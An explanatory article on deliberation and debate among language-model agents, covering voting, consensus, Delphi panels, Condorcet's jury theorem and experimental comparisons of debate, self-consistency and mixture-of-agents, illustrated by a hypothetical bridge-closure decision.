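# Deliberation and Argument-Based Consensus Among AI Agents

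## What it means for AI agents to deliberate

In deliberation among AI agents, several agents, each running on a large language model, exchange reasons about a question before settling on a joint answer. Researchers have tried it on school arithmetic, medical diagnosis, legal argument and fake news detection. Some propose it as a way for groups of agents to make decisions that are more accurate than a single model's, or closer to what the people affected would want. The field is young. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies, none published before 2023. Of these, 70 appeared in 2025, although the search ended in July of that year.

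In an imaginary case, a city has an inspection report on an ageing road bridge, and five agents must decide whether the report justifies closing it. The summary describes the main girders as worn but serviceable. A table near the end lists how much steel each girder has lost to rust. Closing the bridge would add eleven minutes to the ambulance route from the east bank to the hospital.

### Agents, votes, consensus and judges

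*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes the effects and adapts its behaviour to the feedback. Each agent discussed here consists of a language model plus a harness, the ordinary program code that writes the model's prompts, stores its memory and calls its tools. Agents in deliberation experiments are usually simpler. Often their only action is to write a message and their only feedback is what the other agents write. Five agents may well be five copies of one model, each with its own instructions and record of the conversation.

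The simplest way to combine several agents' answers is a majority vote, in which each agent answers alone and the most frequent answer wins. When the answers all come from sampling one model many times, researchers call the method self-consistency. In deliberation, the agents also exchange reasons before the group decides, and any agent may revise its answer during the exchange. The group still needs a rule for stopping, which may itself be a vote.

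Consensus means that all agents, or a share fixed in advance, hold the same answer. *L-MAD* (2026), a comparison of debate designs on legal reasoning, contrasts consensus with voting. Under a consensus rule, the agents keep negotiating until agreement passes a threshold. Under a voting rule, they vote after a set number of rounds, with one more round and a second vote to break a tie. Human panels also use thresholds for consensus. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a review of 287 studies that polled experts by questionnaire, lists 232 that defined consensus as a percentage in agreement, usually 70, 75 or 80%. With five agents, each of these thresholds requires four to agree, so a three-to-two split decides a majority vote but falls short of consensus.

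A judge is a person or model that considers the agents' arguments without joining the debate, then decides. The group made the final decision in 52.3% of the 151 debate designs that Motger and colleagues found in their studies, and a judge did in 39.1%.

Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary beyond these basics. Motger and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of debate among agents. Some researchers require a common final answer, some do not require agreement, and some have a judge manage the exchange. Their survey counts any discussion in which two or more agents can put opposing arguments on the same task over several rounds, and it excludes a single model that criticises its own draft. Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, reserves "deliberation" for a stricter process with labelled moves, fixed phases and a record of dissent, and treats free debate as separate.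 The wider usage, in which multi-agent debate is the common form of deliberation, covers more of the literature.

### One round of debate

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a compact notation for the standard procedure. The N agents are numbered i = 1 to N, the rounds t are numbered from 0, and y(i,t) is agent i's answer at round t. In the bridge example, N = 5 and each answer is either "close" or "keep open".

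At t = 0, each agent reads the report and answers without seeing the others' answers. Agents 1, 2 and 3 answer "keep open" and cite the summary. Agent 4 answers "close" because the table shows that one girder has lost 38% of its steel, and the report's limit is 30%. Agent 5 also answers "close", but cites only the bridge's age.

The harness then copies the answers and reasons into every agent's next prompt. The wording can be plain. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed each agent the others' solutions and asked for an "updated response".

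The revision step follows at t = 1. Agents 1 and 2 look up the table, find the 38% and change to "close". Agent 3 has the same argument in its prompt but stays with "keep open", saying that a single reading may be a measurement error. Agent 5 changes to "keep open" and mentions only that most of the others held that view.

The agents vote according to their latest answers, and the result is three to two for closing the bridge. At t = 0, they would have voted three to two to keep it open, but three of the five agents have since changed sides. If "close" is the right answer, agents 1 and 2 each made a correction, a change from wrong to right, while agent 5's change from right to wrong is a subversion. Agent 5's change is also a case of conformity, because it responded to the number of agents on the other side and ignored their reasons.

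Most experiments run more than one round. After T rounds a voting function V turns the last answers into the decision:

y(T) = V( y(1,T), y(2,T), …, y(N,T) )

With T = 0 this is a plain majority vote, so an experimenter can measure what discussion adds by comparing the same agents' votes before and after it. Discussion also takes more computation, because N agents and T rounds require N(T + 1) calls to the model, and the prompts grow longer as messages accumulate. In the bridge example, two rounds of discussion require fifteen calls, while a vote alone requires five.

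Designs differ in which agents read each other's messages and when. In 72.2% of the designs that Motger and colleagues surveyed, every agent reads every other. Agents write at the same time in 47.0% of the designs and take turns in 42.4%, which can let an early speaker anchor the rest. The procedure does not guarantee that the agents will agree at the end, though Du and colleagues found that they almost always did.

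### Expert panels and formal argument

The cycle of answering alone, reading the others' answers and revising is much older than language models. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described a technique they had begun to develop a decade earlier at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to obtain the most reliable consensus of expert opinion. *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) describes the procedure. Experts fill in a questionnaire with numerical estimates, such as the date by which some technology will exist. The organisers send back the median and the range that holds the middle half of the answers, and ask for revisions. Anyone still far from the median must give reasons. The organisers circulate a summary of these reasons, and then the counter-arguments. The group's answer is a statistical summary of the final round,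 normally the median.

In Delphi, unlike in agent debate, the experts stay anonymous and nobody presses them to agree. Dalkey considered both features essential. He complained that committees tend to follow whoever talks most, though talkativeness has no significant correlation with competence, and that group pressure rewards compromise.

The evidence for the Delphi method was suggestive but thin. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) reports an experiment in which ten graduate students, in two groups of five, answered twenty almanac questions, half by questionnaire and half by structured discussion. The questionnaire answer was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussed answer on 7, a difference that is not statistically significant taken alone. It was also unclear what produced the gains. In an earlier RAND exercise, a control group that reconsidered its answers without feedback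 did as well as the group that received feedback. In Dalkey's later experiments, answers improved with feedback but not with reconsideration alone. In *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, Sackman (1974) judged the conventional technique unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the whole Delphi panel with a language model given five personas, and had it estimate how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. However, the panel answered only once in this test, so the results support pooling several estimates but don't show what exchanging reasons would add.

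A second source is the formal study of argument. Long before language models could hold a discussion, computer scientists worked out rules for deciding which claims to accept when arguments attack one another, most notably in Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), a study of simulated coalition talks, credits this tradition with a principled vocabulary for offers, concessions and consensus, but criticizes it for assuming that agents cooperate. Debate between language models in its present form began in 2023 with work by Du and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues. A separate proposal from 2018 was to supervise AI by having debates take place before a judge.

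### Correct, fitting or acceptable

"Should the bridge close?" combines questions of fact and questions of value. The load the girder can still carry and its chance of failing before the next inspection are matters of fact, and engineers could test at least the load directly. Measurement can't settle how great a risk of collapse is tolerable for the sake of quicker ambulances, or who should bear that risk, because those are matters of value. A bare answer of "close" or "keep open" doesn't separate the two, even though Agent 3 might accept every figure in the table and still put the ambulances first.

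Dalkey had the same difficulty with human panels. All his experiments concerned facts, and the prevailing opinion at the time was that value judgments could not be true or accurate in any clear sense. He proposed testing value judgments indirectly, by checking that a panel's judgments were not scattered arbitrarily, converged with feedback, and resembled those of a similar panel. But a panel whose members all shared one prejudice could pass all three tests. Dalkey also noted some evidence that people converge very little when they state how they personally feel about a question.

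A group decision can therefore succeed in different ways. It is correct if it matches facts that don't depend on what the group thinks. It is aligned if it fits the values and intentions of the people it is meant to serve. It is procedurally acceptable if those people, including the ones who wanted another outcome, could accept how the group reached it.

Political philosophers have long argued over how much procedure and results each matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, some hold that legitimacy rests primarily on procedure, and others that it depends at least partly on the values a decision realises. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund argues that democracy owes some of its value to applying intelligence to the question of what to do. He also gives reasons why many theorists prefer to leave correctness out. Political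 questions may have no correct answers, and if they do, the search for them seems to favour rule by a wise elite. Procedure alone seems insufficient for the bridge, since a coin toss gives both sides an equal chance but few people would drive across on the strength of it. Yet Estlund sees strong arguments against any theory on which a decision is legitimate exactly when it is correct.

Meeting one of these standards is poor evidence of meeting another. The agents could estimate the chance of failure exactly but keep the bridge open to protect toll income, even though the residents would gladly have taken the detour. They could faithfully apply the residents' own limit on risk to a figure they had misread. They could answer every objection, record the dissent, publish their reasons and still overlook the table. Prakash acknowledges this limitation in his own protocol, whose guarantee he calls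 "procedural, not epistemic". An official who reruns the agents until they answer "close" may get the right answer, even the one the residents want, by a method the residents have good reason to reject.

Most published experiments test correctness. Motger and colleagues found that most studies use general knowledge, mathematics or formal reasoning, where a known answer makes scoring easy. A higher score on these tasks gives little reason to expect that the same agents would weigh ambulances against collapse as the residents do. Agreement alone meets none of the standards, since five agents can agree on an answer that comes from misreading a table.

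Researchers disagree about how groups of agents should deliberate to reach good decisions. Some rely on the exchange of arguments to expose mistakes, while others hold that independent answers and a vote work as well with fewer resources. A third group would map the contradictions between claims as a graph and compute which claims stand. Others favor fixed rules for how discussion proceeds and ends, or a separate judge. Much of the disagreement is about whether agents change their answers because of the arguments or because of how many other agents disagree, and whether agents built on the same or similar models differ enough to catch one another's errors. Researchers also dispute whether gains on questions with known answers carry over to moral and political ones, whether large groups can drift into agreement without any reasons, and whether an agreement is worth much when some of the agents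 are faulty or dishonest.

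## The case for exchanging arguments

People who favour discussion expect corrections, like those of agents 1 and 2 in the bridge example, to outnumber cases where an agent gives up a right answer.

### How discussion could correct a mistake

Checking a step can be much easier than producing it. To find the 38%, an agent has to read past a reassuring summary, go through the whole table near the end and compare each girder with the limit. To check it, agents 1 and 2 only had to look up one row and compare two numbers. Similarly, finding the factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to check is quick. Agents lose this advantage if, like agent 5, they count how many others hold each answer instead of checking.

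A conflicting answer can also expose an unstated assumption. Agents 1, 2 and 3 assumed that the summary described the worst girder as well as the typical one. An agent could reread its own answer several times without noticing this assumption, but a conflicting answer gives it a reason to look for where the two readings differ.

Discussion might also combine partial solutions. Suppose agent 4 had seen only the 38% in the table and agent 2 had seen only the limit. Neither agent alone could justify closing the bridge, and counting their separate answers would not combine the two facts. Researchers test this ability with hidden-profile tasks, which give each member only part of the information the group needs.

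Whether discussion helps overall depends on how often each kind of change happens. Let p be the share of agents who start out right, c the share of wrong agents who make a correction, and s the share of right agents who suffer a subversion. After the discussion, the share who are right is

p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c

If "close" is the right answer to the bridge question, p = 2/5, c = 2/3 and s = 1/2, which gives p′ = 3/5. The share of right agents rises whenever (1 − p)c is greater than ps. On an easy question where 80% of the agents start out right, only 20% are left to correct, so wrong agents must be more than four times as likely to change as right ones for the share to rise.

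### The first experiments

In most of their 2023 experiments, Du and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate for two rounds. On 100 arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. On 100 grade-school mathematics problems, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. The reported uncertainty is roughly two to five points per score, so debate's lead over voting is convincing in arithmetic but could be chance in grade-school mathematics.

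Debate also raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 63.9% for a single agent to 71.1%. Du and colleagues left majority voting out of their factual tests because individual responses were hard to compare. This makes sense for the biographies they also tested, but multiple-choice votes are easy to count.

In their most interesting cases, every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one. A vote can't do this, because it can only return an answer that some agent gave. But the transcripts leave some doubt about how such changes come about. In one problem about a treasure chest, an agent first counted 225 gems. After reading another agent's solution, it corrected the number of rubies but kept a mistake about the emeralds, and arrived at 560. In the next round it accepted the other agent's correct answer, 595, without saying where its own calculation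 had gone wrong. The first revision looks like checking, while the second could be checking or copying.

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, observed that models reviewing their own work tend to keep an answer once they have settled on it, even if it is wrong. In their design, two debaters take opposing sides, and a judge can stop the debate once it finds a satisfactory answer. One of their puzzles asks how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. Dividing one circumference by the other gives three, and a single model that reviewed this answer confirmed it. In the debate, the opposing side pointed out that travelling around the large circle adds a turn, which makes four.

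On 200 puzzles with tempting wrong answers, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0% alone, so switching to a better model helped more than debating. The comparison with self-consistency may also be unfair. Liang and colleagues report running their experiments at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. If they used it for self-consistency too, the answers being voted on would have varied little, so voting could not have helped much.

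They also found that more argument isn't always better. On translation tasks, debaters did best when given a moderate instruction to disagree and worse when told to disagree on every point. Going from two debaters to four lowered human ratings of the translations from 3.69 to 3.49 out of 5, apparently because the models lost track of the longer exchange. Du and colleagues, by contrast, found that arithmetic improved as they added agents.

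Later comparisons weakened both founding results. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues found debate no better than self-consistency on grade-school mathematics when both used the same number of model responses. *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) tested both debate designs with ChatGPT on samples of 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Self-consistency beat Du's design on three benchmarks and Liang's on all five.

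### Different models and weighted votes

Chen and colleagues suspected that copies of one model were too similar to help each other much. Their system, ReConcile, puts ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 in one discussion. Each agent gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. In the next round, each agent sees everyone's answers, sorted into groups, with the explanations and confidence scores. Its prompt also contains examples of human explanations that had corrected the other agents' mistakes, as a guide to what might persuade them. The discussion ends when all three agree or after three rounds.

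ReConcile then takes a weighted vote. In the notation used for debate, with p(i,t) as agent i's confidence at round t, the score of an answer a is

score(a) = Σ f(p(i,t)), summed over the agents with y(i,t) = a

and the answer with the highest score wins. The function f adjusts the confidence scores, since models are often poor judges of their own certainty. If the bridge agents split three to two for "keep open", with adjusted weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 against 0.9 and 0.8, "close" wins by 1.7 to 1.4.

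ReConcile scored 79.0% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer, compared with 71.3% for the best debate among copies of one model. Replacing its three models with three copies of ChatGPT cut the score to 72.2%. Dropping the confidence scores cut it only to 77.7%, so the weighted vote contributed little.

Chen and colleagues also scored the group after each round. The three models' weighted vote was right 74.3% of the time before any discussion, already better than single-model debate, and 79.0% after two rounds. This gain of almost five points is better evidence for discussion than the comparison with other systems, though it comes from 100 questions and the discussion used more computation than the initial vote.

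### Comparing methods at similar cost

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed another way for agents to use each other's work. In a mixture of agents, several "proposers" answer independently. Each agent in the next layer reads all their answers and writes a new one that combines the best of them. After one or more such layers, a single "aggregator" reads the latest answers and writes the final one. In the bridge example, an aggregator could adopt agent 4's argument from the table even if every other agent had missed it.

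With six open models as proposers, mixture-of-agents won 65.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 evaluator compares responses to everyday instructions with those of a reference model. GPT-4o alone won 57.5%. The method also worked better when the aggregator wrote a new answer than when it picked one of the proposals. It is doubtful that this counts as debate, because no model has to defend an earlier answer, and Motger and colleagues exclude one-directional feedback from their definition. The results are therefore more direct evidence for sharing reasons than for arguing back and forth.

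Wunderlich and colleagues compared these methods at similar levels of compute. They tested 34 configurations, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They repeated the comparison on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and with a smaller model of 8 billion parameters. They measured compute by estimated running time, which includes the time spent moving the model's weights through memory as well as the arithmetic. The baseline was one answer with step-by-step reasoning, and the highest compute limits were about twenty times its running time.

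| Method | Best configuration on MMLU-Pro | Accuracy | When it is the efficient choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | One call | 64.3% | Easy questions |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 68.7% | Budgets up to about three times a single answer |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% | More efficient than self-consistency when agents outnumber rounds |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 agents, 4 layers | 71.4% | Larger budgets, usually with one more agent than layers |

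Debate and mixture-of-agents beat self-consistency by 1.3 and 2.7 points respectively. A fourth method, in which one agent repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer, did worse than a single answer. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-agents scales better than debate because debaters' prompts contain the whole earlier exchange, while each new layer receives only the output of the layer before it. They also found that a budget of about five times that of a single answer captures most of the available gain.

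These leads are small. Each score has a margin of error of about three points either way, and each figure in the table is the best of several configurations. The budgets are also comparable but not identical, since the winning mixture made 16 calls to the model, while self-consistency levelled off at around ten. The pattern is more persuasive than any single lead, because mixtures with one more agent than layers also tended to be efficient on BBH and with the smaller model.

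The choice of model mattered more than the method. No configuration of the 8B model reached 53%, although the largest ones cost more than a single answer from the 70B model, which scored 64.3%. Weak partners could even make a strong model worse. When the 70B model aggregated proposals from 8B agents, it scored 52.9%, more than eleven points below its score alone. If checking an answer were reliably easier than producing one, the 70B model should have been able to reject the bad proposals and keep its own answer.

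Wang and colleagues had found that models usually wrote better responses after reading other models' work, even when that work was worse than their own. The task may explain the difference. A writer can borrow a good paragraph from a poor essay, but a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question contains less that is worth reusing.

### A panel of doctors in one model

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, a Microsoft diagnostic system in which one language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses, and another chooses tests to distinguish between them. A third, the challenger, looks for contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. After debating, the panel asks the patient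 questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

Microsoft tested its AI diagnostic system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with a short summary, and a separate model reveals further findings only on request. An updated study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the study's main result as 83% accuracy on the *New England Journal* cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference material. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish outcomes for patients.

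A comparison with physicians can't show whether the panel helps, because the underlying model might do just as well alone. According to IT之家, much of the improvement in the 2026 study came from better models, and the panel added to it. The 2025 paper tested OpenAI's o3 model both ways, and it diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly alone and 81.9% with the panel, a difference that was not statistically significant. The panel did produce a statistically significant reduction in testing costs, from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Running several panels in parallel and having another panel choose among their diagnoses raised accuracy to 85.5%, a statistically significant gain, but some of it may come from repeated sampling rather than discussion. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by 11 points on average, and weaker models tended to gain most.

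Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion. The model working alone received a minimal prompt, while the panel's instructions told it to rank hypotheses, look for contrary evidence and weigh the cost of tests. A single agent with the same instructions might have done as well. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital patient had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 suspected antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. In the panel, the doctor in charge of hypotheses suggested a toxin from the hospital in the first round, and a direct question settled the diagnosis. Good instructions could explain this success without the challenger's help.

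### Training agents to deliberate

None of the models in these systems were trained for debate. Du and colleagues found their agents rather "agreeable" and suspected that this came partly from training models to follow instructions and please human raters. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. ReConcile also tries to teach debate through the prompt, using examples of persuasive explanations. Removing these examples lowered its StrategyQA score by 4.5 points.

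Du and colleagues proposed training the original model on data from debates, so that it might keep some of the benefit without running a full debate. More recent proposals, including two that *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) cites, include reinforcement learning to prepare reasoning models for debate and a training procedure that internalizes debate within a model. To show that such training improves deliberation, an experiment would have to compare the agents' accuracy before and after discussion, because training that simply makes each agent better at the task would raise both scores.

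### Gains over a single answer

The main objection to this case is that many of the gains were measured against one agent answering once. A system that calls a model ten times should beat one that calls it once, whether or not its agents discuss anything. Choi and colleagues attribute most of the gains from debate to voting. The objection applies to the factual tests by Du and colleagues and to much of the original evidence for mixture-of-agents. The comparison between MAI-DxO's panel and a minimally prompted model has a similar weakness.

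Defenders can reply that debate and mixture-of-agents still outperformed self-consistency when Wunderlich and colleagues compared them at similar cost. They can also point to the groups that reached a right answer none of their members had started with. Finally, they can argue that most researchers have tested only a narrow range of designs. Motger and colleagues found that the field had settled on its usual procedure by convention, without systematic comparison, so poor results for that procedure are little evidence against the alternatives. This last reply is weaker, since defenders could excuse almost any failure by pointing to untried designs.

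The lead at similar cost is the best of these replies, but it comes from models that don't reason at length before answering. Reasoning models can already check and revise their work on their own, which may leave less for other agents to correct. Results from Nori and colleagues give this worry some support. The standard panel significantly improved the accuracy of every model except o3 and o4-mini, which are both reasoning models.

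## The case for independent answers and a vote

If several agents answer the bridge question without reading one another's messages, their vote can be more accurate than any of them alone. This gain comes entirely from counting the answers, so anyone who claims that discussion improves decisions has to show that it improves on the vote. Supporters of voting think discussion usually adds very little. They rely on a theorem from 1785, a recent proof about debate between language models, and a growing number of experiments that compare debate with a vote.

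### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem is due to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. Suppose a question has two possible answers, every voter has the same probability p of choosing the right one, and the voters' mistakes are independent. If p is above 1/2, adding voters two at a time (to avoid ties) makes the majority more likely to be right, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If p is below 1/2, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

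Suppose "close" is the right answer and each of the five bridge agents has a 60% chance of giving it. The majority is right if three, four or five agents are right, which has a probability of

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The vote is therefore right about 68% of the time, eight percentage points more often than a single agent. With 25 agents, it is right about 85% of the time, because adding agents makes the majority more likely to choose the answer each agent already leans toward. But this also makes the vote worse if the reassuring summary misleads the agents so badly that each has only a 40% chance of being right. Five agents would then reach the right majority about 32% of the time, and 25 agents only 15%.

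The assumption of independence is also doubtful for language models. Copies of one model reading the same report tend to make the same mistakes, so five of their votes are less informative than five independent votes.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one doesn't need a majority to win. It only has to be the likeliest. Choi and colleagues prove that, with K possible answers, N independent agents and a gap Δ between the probabilities of the right answer and its closest rival,

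P(the vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²), provided that N > K/Δ²

This guarantee is of little use for small groups. With four possible answers and a gap of ten percentage points, it requires more than 400 agents. Choi and colleagues also prove a bound for groups of any size whose members are right more than half the time. For the five bridge agents, each right 60% of the time, this bound guarantees only that the vote is right at least 10% of the time, while the exact figure is 68%. The case for voting in small groups therefore depends on direct calculation and experiments.

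### Debate as a way of counting

Choi and colleagues use a simple model to work out what debate adds to a vote. Each agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. An agent deciding whether to close a bridge, with the numbers (3, 2), leans towards closing it, as if it had already seen three votes to close the bridge and two to keep it open.

To answer, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about proportions. The draws centre on 3/5 and 2/5, and would scatter less if the numbers were larger. The agent then picks an answer at random with the probabilities it drew. Over many repetitions, it answers "close" 60% of the time.

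In each round of debate, the agent reads the latest answers, including its own, and adds one to its number for each answer it sees. Suppose all five agents start at (3, 2). On average, three of them answer "close" and two answer "keep open". An agent's expected belief in "close" after the exchange is

(3 + 5 × 0.6) / (5 + 5) = 6/10 = 0.6

which is where it started. In any single debate the belief may well move. It rises to 0.8 if all five agents answer "close" and falls to 0.3 if none do, but these movements cancel on average.

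The same happens with other numbers. Let b be the agent's current belief in the right answer, S the sum of its numbers and n the number of answers it reads. If the agents it reads are right with an average probability of b, its expected belief after the round is

(Sb + nb) / (S + n) = b

Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale. One example is a gambler's money in a series of fair bets, which may rise or fall but on average stays the same. Choi and colleagues conclude that debate corrects some answers and makes others wrong without raising expected accuracy, and that majority voting does "essentially all the work".

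Their proof is about each agent's expected belief, and the group's final vote can still become less accurate. In the bridge example, the vote is right 68.3% of the time before any discussion. After one round, all five agents share the same belief, somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8, and their vote is right 66.7% of the time on average across the possible outcomes. Accuracy falls because lowering the shared belief from 0.6 to 0.4 takes 37 points off the vote's accuracy, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 adds only 26. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) notes that debate may change how much answers vary, or how closely the agents' answers are correlated, even if expected accuracy stays the same.

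### What the proof leaves out

The agents in this model count one another's answers but never read the arguments. Agent 4's figure of 38% from the table and agent 5's remark about the bridge's age each add one to the count for "close". No agent can look up the table, find the 38% and change its mind because of it. The proof therefore shows that agents gain nothing on average by counting one another's answers, but it leaves open whether good arguments help, because it assumes they have no effect.

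The proof also requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, itself included. This holds when identical agents all read one another, as in standard debate, and when they debate in separate groups. It also holds trivially when no agent reads any other.

The condition can fail even with identical agents if some of them can't see each other's answers. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, where each starts at (1, 1) and reads only its own answer and those of its immediate neighbours. If only an agent at one end answers correctly, the three beliefs become 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. The middle agent's belief is now 0.40, but the average belief behind the answers it reads next is about 0.38. The condition also fails when agents differ in ability. If one agent is right 60% of the time and the others 90%, reading each other's answers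 should, on average, make the weaker agent more accurate and the others less so.

A simple change to how answers are counted can make debate raise or lower expected belief in the right answer. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the model but weight each answer by the confidence of the agent that gave it. They prove that expected belief in the right answer rises if confident answers are more often correct. Suppose that right answers in the bridge example count for 1.5 each because the agents giving them are more confident, while wrong answers still count for 1. One round then raises expected belief from 0.60 to about 0.65. Expected belief would fall if the wrong agents were the confident ones.

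To guard against this, Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to state their confidence accurately and to use other agents' confidence. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, a vote among five untrained Llama agents scored 29.0%, and debate among the trained agents scored 35.2%. This comparison favors debate, because training may have made each agent better at answering questions. A version with more varied starting answers, trained without a reward for accurate confidence, scored 35.0%, so the confidence reward may have added almost nothing on GPQA. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model reduces changes of belief to simple counting.

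### From early doubts to a direct comparison

Doubts about debate arose soon after the first positive results. In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) compared several debate designs with other prompting methods on seven datasets, using GPT-3.5. Debate didn't reliably beat self-consistency or other ways of combining independent attempts, and no method was best on every dataset. But debate was sensitive to its settings, and when the researchers adjusted how readily the agents agreed with one another, it could outperform every non-debate method they tested.

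In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate designs with four models on nine benchmarks. No design significantly beat a single agent told to reason step by step in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, even though debate made about six calls to the model and the single agent made one. Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote among independently sampled answers, usually did better than both.

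Zhang and colleagues also found a likely reason for the earlier enthusiasm for debate. With GPT-4o-mini, debate beat a single agent in 34 of 45 comparisons when the single agent was not told to reason step by step. Some of the gains that researchers had credited to discussion may therefore have come from getting the agents to write out their reasoning.

Choi and colleagues separated discussion from voting more directly. They asked five agents to answer alone, recorded the vote, and compared it with the vote after debate. Their seven benchmarks covered arithmetic, grade-school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common-sense question, and human preferences between pairs of AI responses. The table gives average accuracy with and without the arithmetic benchmark.

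| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, all seven | Qwen2.5-7B, without arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B, all seven | Llama 3.1 8B, without arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 70.5% | 62.0% | 60.2% |
| Majority vote | 76.9% | 73.2% | 72.4% | 69.7% |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 73.4% | 69.3% | 67.2% |
| Debate, 3 rounds | 71.1% | 71.8% | 67.9% | 65.4% |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 71.1% | 67.6% | 64.7% |

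Voting has the highest average score for both models, and debate gets worse with more rounds, which also take more computation. But Qwen's overall gap between voting and debate comes almost entirely from the 100 arithmetic problems, on which voting scored 99% and two-round debate scored 76%. Without those problems, the two methods score almost the same for Qwen, while voting still leads by about 2.5 points for Llama.

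The benchmark on human preferences is the closest of the seven to a question of values. Agents must pick which of two responses people had judged more helpful or less harmful. When the agents ran on Qwen, a single agent, the vote and every length of debate in the table all scored between 47% and 51%, which is about chance. Neither voting nor debate could make up for the near-chance accuracy of the individual agents.

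The way researchers extract answers from the agents' text can change which method scores higher. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, Choi and colleagues scored the same Qwen-based methods with their own procedure and with one from earlier work. Under the earlier procedure, debate led the vote 75.3% to 67.0%. Under their own, which asked agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote led 94.0% to 88.7%. Some early results favoring debate may therefore have come from failures to extract correct answers.

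### Checking the prediction

Choi and colleagues also tested whether real agents behave like their model. They plotted the individual agents' average accuracy in each round, and most of the lines were nearly flat, as the proof predicts. The exception with Qwen was formal logic, where accuracy fell from 49.4% in round 1 to 40.5% in round 5.

The flat lines are weaker evidence than they appear. In the paper's notation, agents give their independent answers in round 0, but the plotted figures start at round 1. Qwen's round 1 accuracy was 54.0% on arithmetic, compared with 81.4% for a single agent, and 77.4% on GSM8K, compared with 87.1%. If round 1 is the first exchange, as the notation suggests, that exchange made the agents much less accurate on both benchmarks, and accuracy levelled off only afterwards. Such a drop would be evidence against both the usefulness of debate and a model in which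 debate is neutral.

Voting also did about as well as debate in smaller tests of more capable models. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and two rounds of debate scored 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, the vote and one round of debate differed by at most about one percentage point on each of four benchmarks. Several of these scores were already close to 100%, which left little room for either method to improve.

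To see how much debate could gain if agents never abandoned correct answers, Choi and colleagues built a version that locks in an agent's answer once it is right, while agents with wrong answers continue to revise. After five rounds, Qwen's average rose to 82.9%, six points above the vote. But the program has to know the right answer to decide which answers to lock, so this method can't be used on questions whose answers are unknown. The figure also overstates the benefit of debate, because the program locks in correct answers that agents reached by luck as well as those they reached through good arguments.

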